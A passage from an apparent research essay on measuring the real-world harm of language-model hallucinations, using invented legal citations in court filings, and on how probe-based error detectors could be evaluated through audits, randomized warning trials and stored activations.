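Court filings are one of the few places where a model's errors are publicly recorded. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus some where AI use was only alleged. The database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

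It isn't clear whether the problem is growing. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, but recent quarters may be incomplete. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, while Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025, so about 230 older cases seem to have been added to the database after the year ended. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), written in October, still describes the number of cases as growing.

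Better models don't obviously explain the decline either. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that were invented or had the wrong case name fell from around 25% in early models to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. Newer models also wrote more citations per document. The newest models tested were from late 2025, so the study can't rule out later improvement.

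None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. They also miss some errors, since a case becomes visible only if someone is caught and the court reports it (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). Even the reported cases are hard to count. In early June 2026, the library found 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's database, 889 with a warning label on the research service Lexis, and 797 on its competitor Westlaw. A British tracker reached 100 entries in October, but Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) warns that its entries include suspected and disputed cases and don't establish how often different groups make errors.

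The biggest gap in the data for testing internal metrics is which model made the error. Only four of the 50 newest decisions in a copy of Charlotin's database from early May 2026 name a product, one of them only as "Claude or ChatGPT". None gives a model version, without which nobody can recover the activations.

Penalties in the same 50 decisions were uneven. Many ended in a warning, and only ten list a financial penalty. The nine in US dollars add up to $41,745, and the two largest account for 60% of that. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a single case that exceeded this total, in which the court ordered a lawyer to pay over $55,000 for the time opposing counsel had spent on the fabrications. Penalties are also only part of the harm, and most of the losses described here fall on people who never used the model. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's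 award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a New York judge who also lists the court's wasted time and the damage to judges falsely named as authors of the invented opinions.

Other legal errors may do more harm than invented cases. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes AI-written briefs that concede points the client didn't need to give up, or drop strong arguments from earlier filings. Such a brief can lose a case without containing any false citations, and it would never appear in Charlotin's database.

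To test an internal metric against harm from court filings, a researcher would have to record:

- The model version, the full prompt, any documents it retrieved, and the answer.
- The metric's score for each citation, from a probe and threshold fixed beforehand.
- Whether the user saw a warning, and what they checked or changed afterwards.
- Whether the citation reached the court.
- An independent check of whether the case exists, contains the quoted words and supports the point, including for filings that nobody challenged.
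- Who noticed the problem, when, and how many hours it cost them.
- The penalty and any effect on the result of the case.

The number of cases shrinks quickly between the invented citation and the penalty. Suppose a model writes 100,000 citations and invents 1,230 of them, or 1.23%, the lowest rate that Liu and colleagues found. If users remove 90% of those before filing and judges notice half of the rest (both figures are made up), judges notice about 60. If one in five of those leads to a financial penalty, as in the 50 decisions, the researcher has 12 penalties to compare with the metric's scores. One filing often contains several invented citations, so there would be fewer than 12 independent cases.

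The metric would also have to beat a simple lookup. Hicks describes a free service that compares citations with a list of more than 18 million and flags those it can't find. Activations would be more useful where a lookup fails, such as when the cited case is real but doesn't support the point. Checking the text with a language model is difficult too. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the false citations, but only about 41% of its flags were right, as calculated from that figure and its F1 score of 55.0%.

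### Studies that could measure harm

An operator could start by randomly auditing unflagged outputs, which removes the distortion from selective checking. A purely random audit rarely finds severe errors, so it makes sense to sample high-stakes outputs more heavily. For example, the operator might check every unflagged court filing but only 1 in 20 of the other unflagged answers, then count each error found in those other answers 20 times.

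A small audit can easily miss rare harm. Penda reviewed 100 random cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. With 95% confidence, that only rules out a rate of harmful advice above about 3%. The clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day, so a tool used on every visit could give harmful advice ten times a day, and an audit of this size would still have about a 37% chance of finding none.

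Auditors' own mistakes can also distort the error rates they report. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in 50 surveys of AI research were false. Correcting the method for extracting and classifying references reduced the figure to about 0.14%. At that rate, a checker that wrongly rejects 1% of genuine references produces about seven false alarms for every fabricated reference.

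To find out whether warnings prevent losses, an operator could run the detector on every answer but show its warnings to only half of the users, chosen at random. The operator could then check whether high scores precede losses among users who see no warnings, and compare the two groups to measure the effect of the warnings. Randomising people is better than randomising individual answers, because someone who learns from one warning may behave differently on the next answer. The Kenyan trial randomised clinicians, probably for similar reasons.

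Such a trial may have to be very large. The Kenyan trial would have needed about 32,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.7%, and allowing for similarities among one clinician's patients would raise that number. Hiding a warning about a dangerous error is also ethically problematic. An operator could show all the most serious warnings and randomise only the doubtful ones, but the trial would then provide little evidence about the errors that matter most.

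Severity-weighted scoring takes less work. Before the test, the people who would be harmed estimate numerically how much harm each kind of error would do, and the researcher reports the share of the total harm that the detector would prevent. The result depends on their estimates, and a few very harmful errors can dominate it, so the researcher should also report the result with those errors left out.

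Stored activations would help investigators work backwards from rare incidents. When a court reports an invented citation, the developer could look up the metric's score for that answer and compare it with the scores for, say, ten random legal answers from the same model and week. The developer wouldn't need outcome data for the millions of answers that caused no trouble. One activation of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so storing one for each of a million answers takes only about 8 gigabytes. A developer who keeps the text and the old model can also recompute the activations later, though keeping the text is worse for users' privacy. But the method covers only incidents that someone notices and reports.

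Some harms can be measured only across a whole population. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) measures how often references in scientific papers match no known publication and subtracts the rate from before language models became common, to account for ordinary typing and matching errors. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites an audit of biomedical papers that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. Figures like these could show whether the problem shrinks after detectors come into wide use, but not which detector helped. Changes in other causes, such as deliberate fraud, may also affect the figures.

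### Is harm data necessary?

Many researchers would say that predicting errors is useful enough by itself. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that uncertainty estimates from a model's internal representations let users detect errors, and that a clinician who sees high uncertainty can override a recommendation. The experiments on warnings suggest that people won't always respond this well, but developers can also use error scores to compare two models or to send questions elsewhere, and can measure the benefit in accuracy or computing costs. The tool-call checker saved 15.8% of the agents' running time, which is useful even if it prevented no harm.

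In some fields, the error itself breaks a rule. According to UNC Law Library, Florida amended its court rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. A lawyer there has reason to want a warning about a false citation even without an estimate of the harm it would cause. Waiting for data on harm would also let people suffer losses that a detector might have prevented.

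This argument is good when the detector adds to existing checks, but weaker when it replaces them. Suppose human reviewers catch half of the 100 errors in the earlier example, regardless of size, which leaves an expected loss of 549. A company then replaces the reviewers with the detector, which catches 90% of the small errors and neither large one. The share of errors caught rises from 50% to 88%, but the expected loss nearly doubles, to about 1,010.
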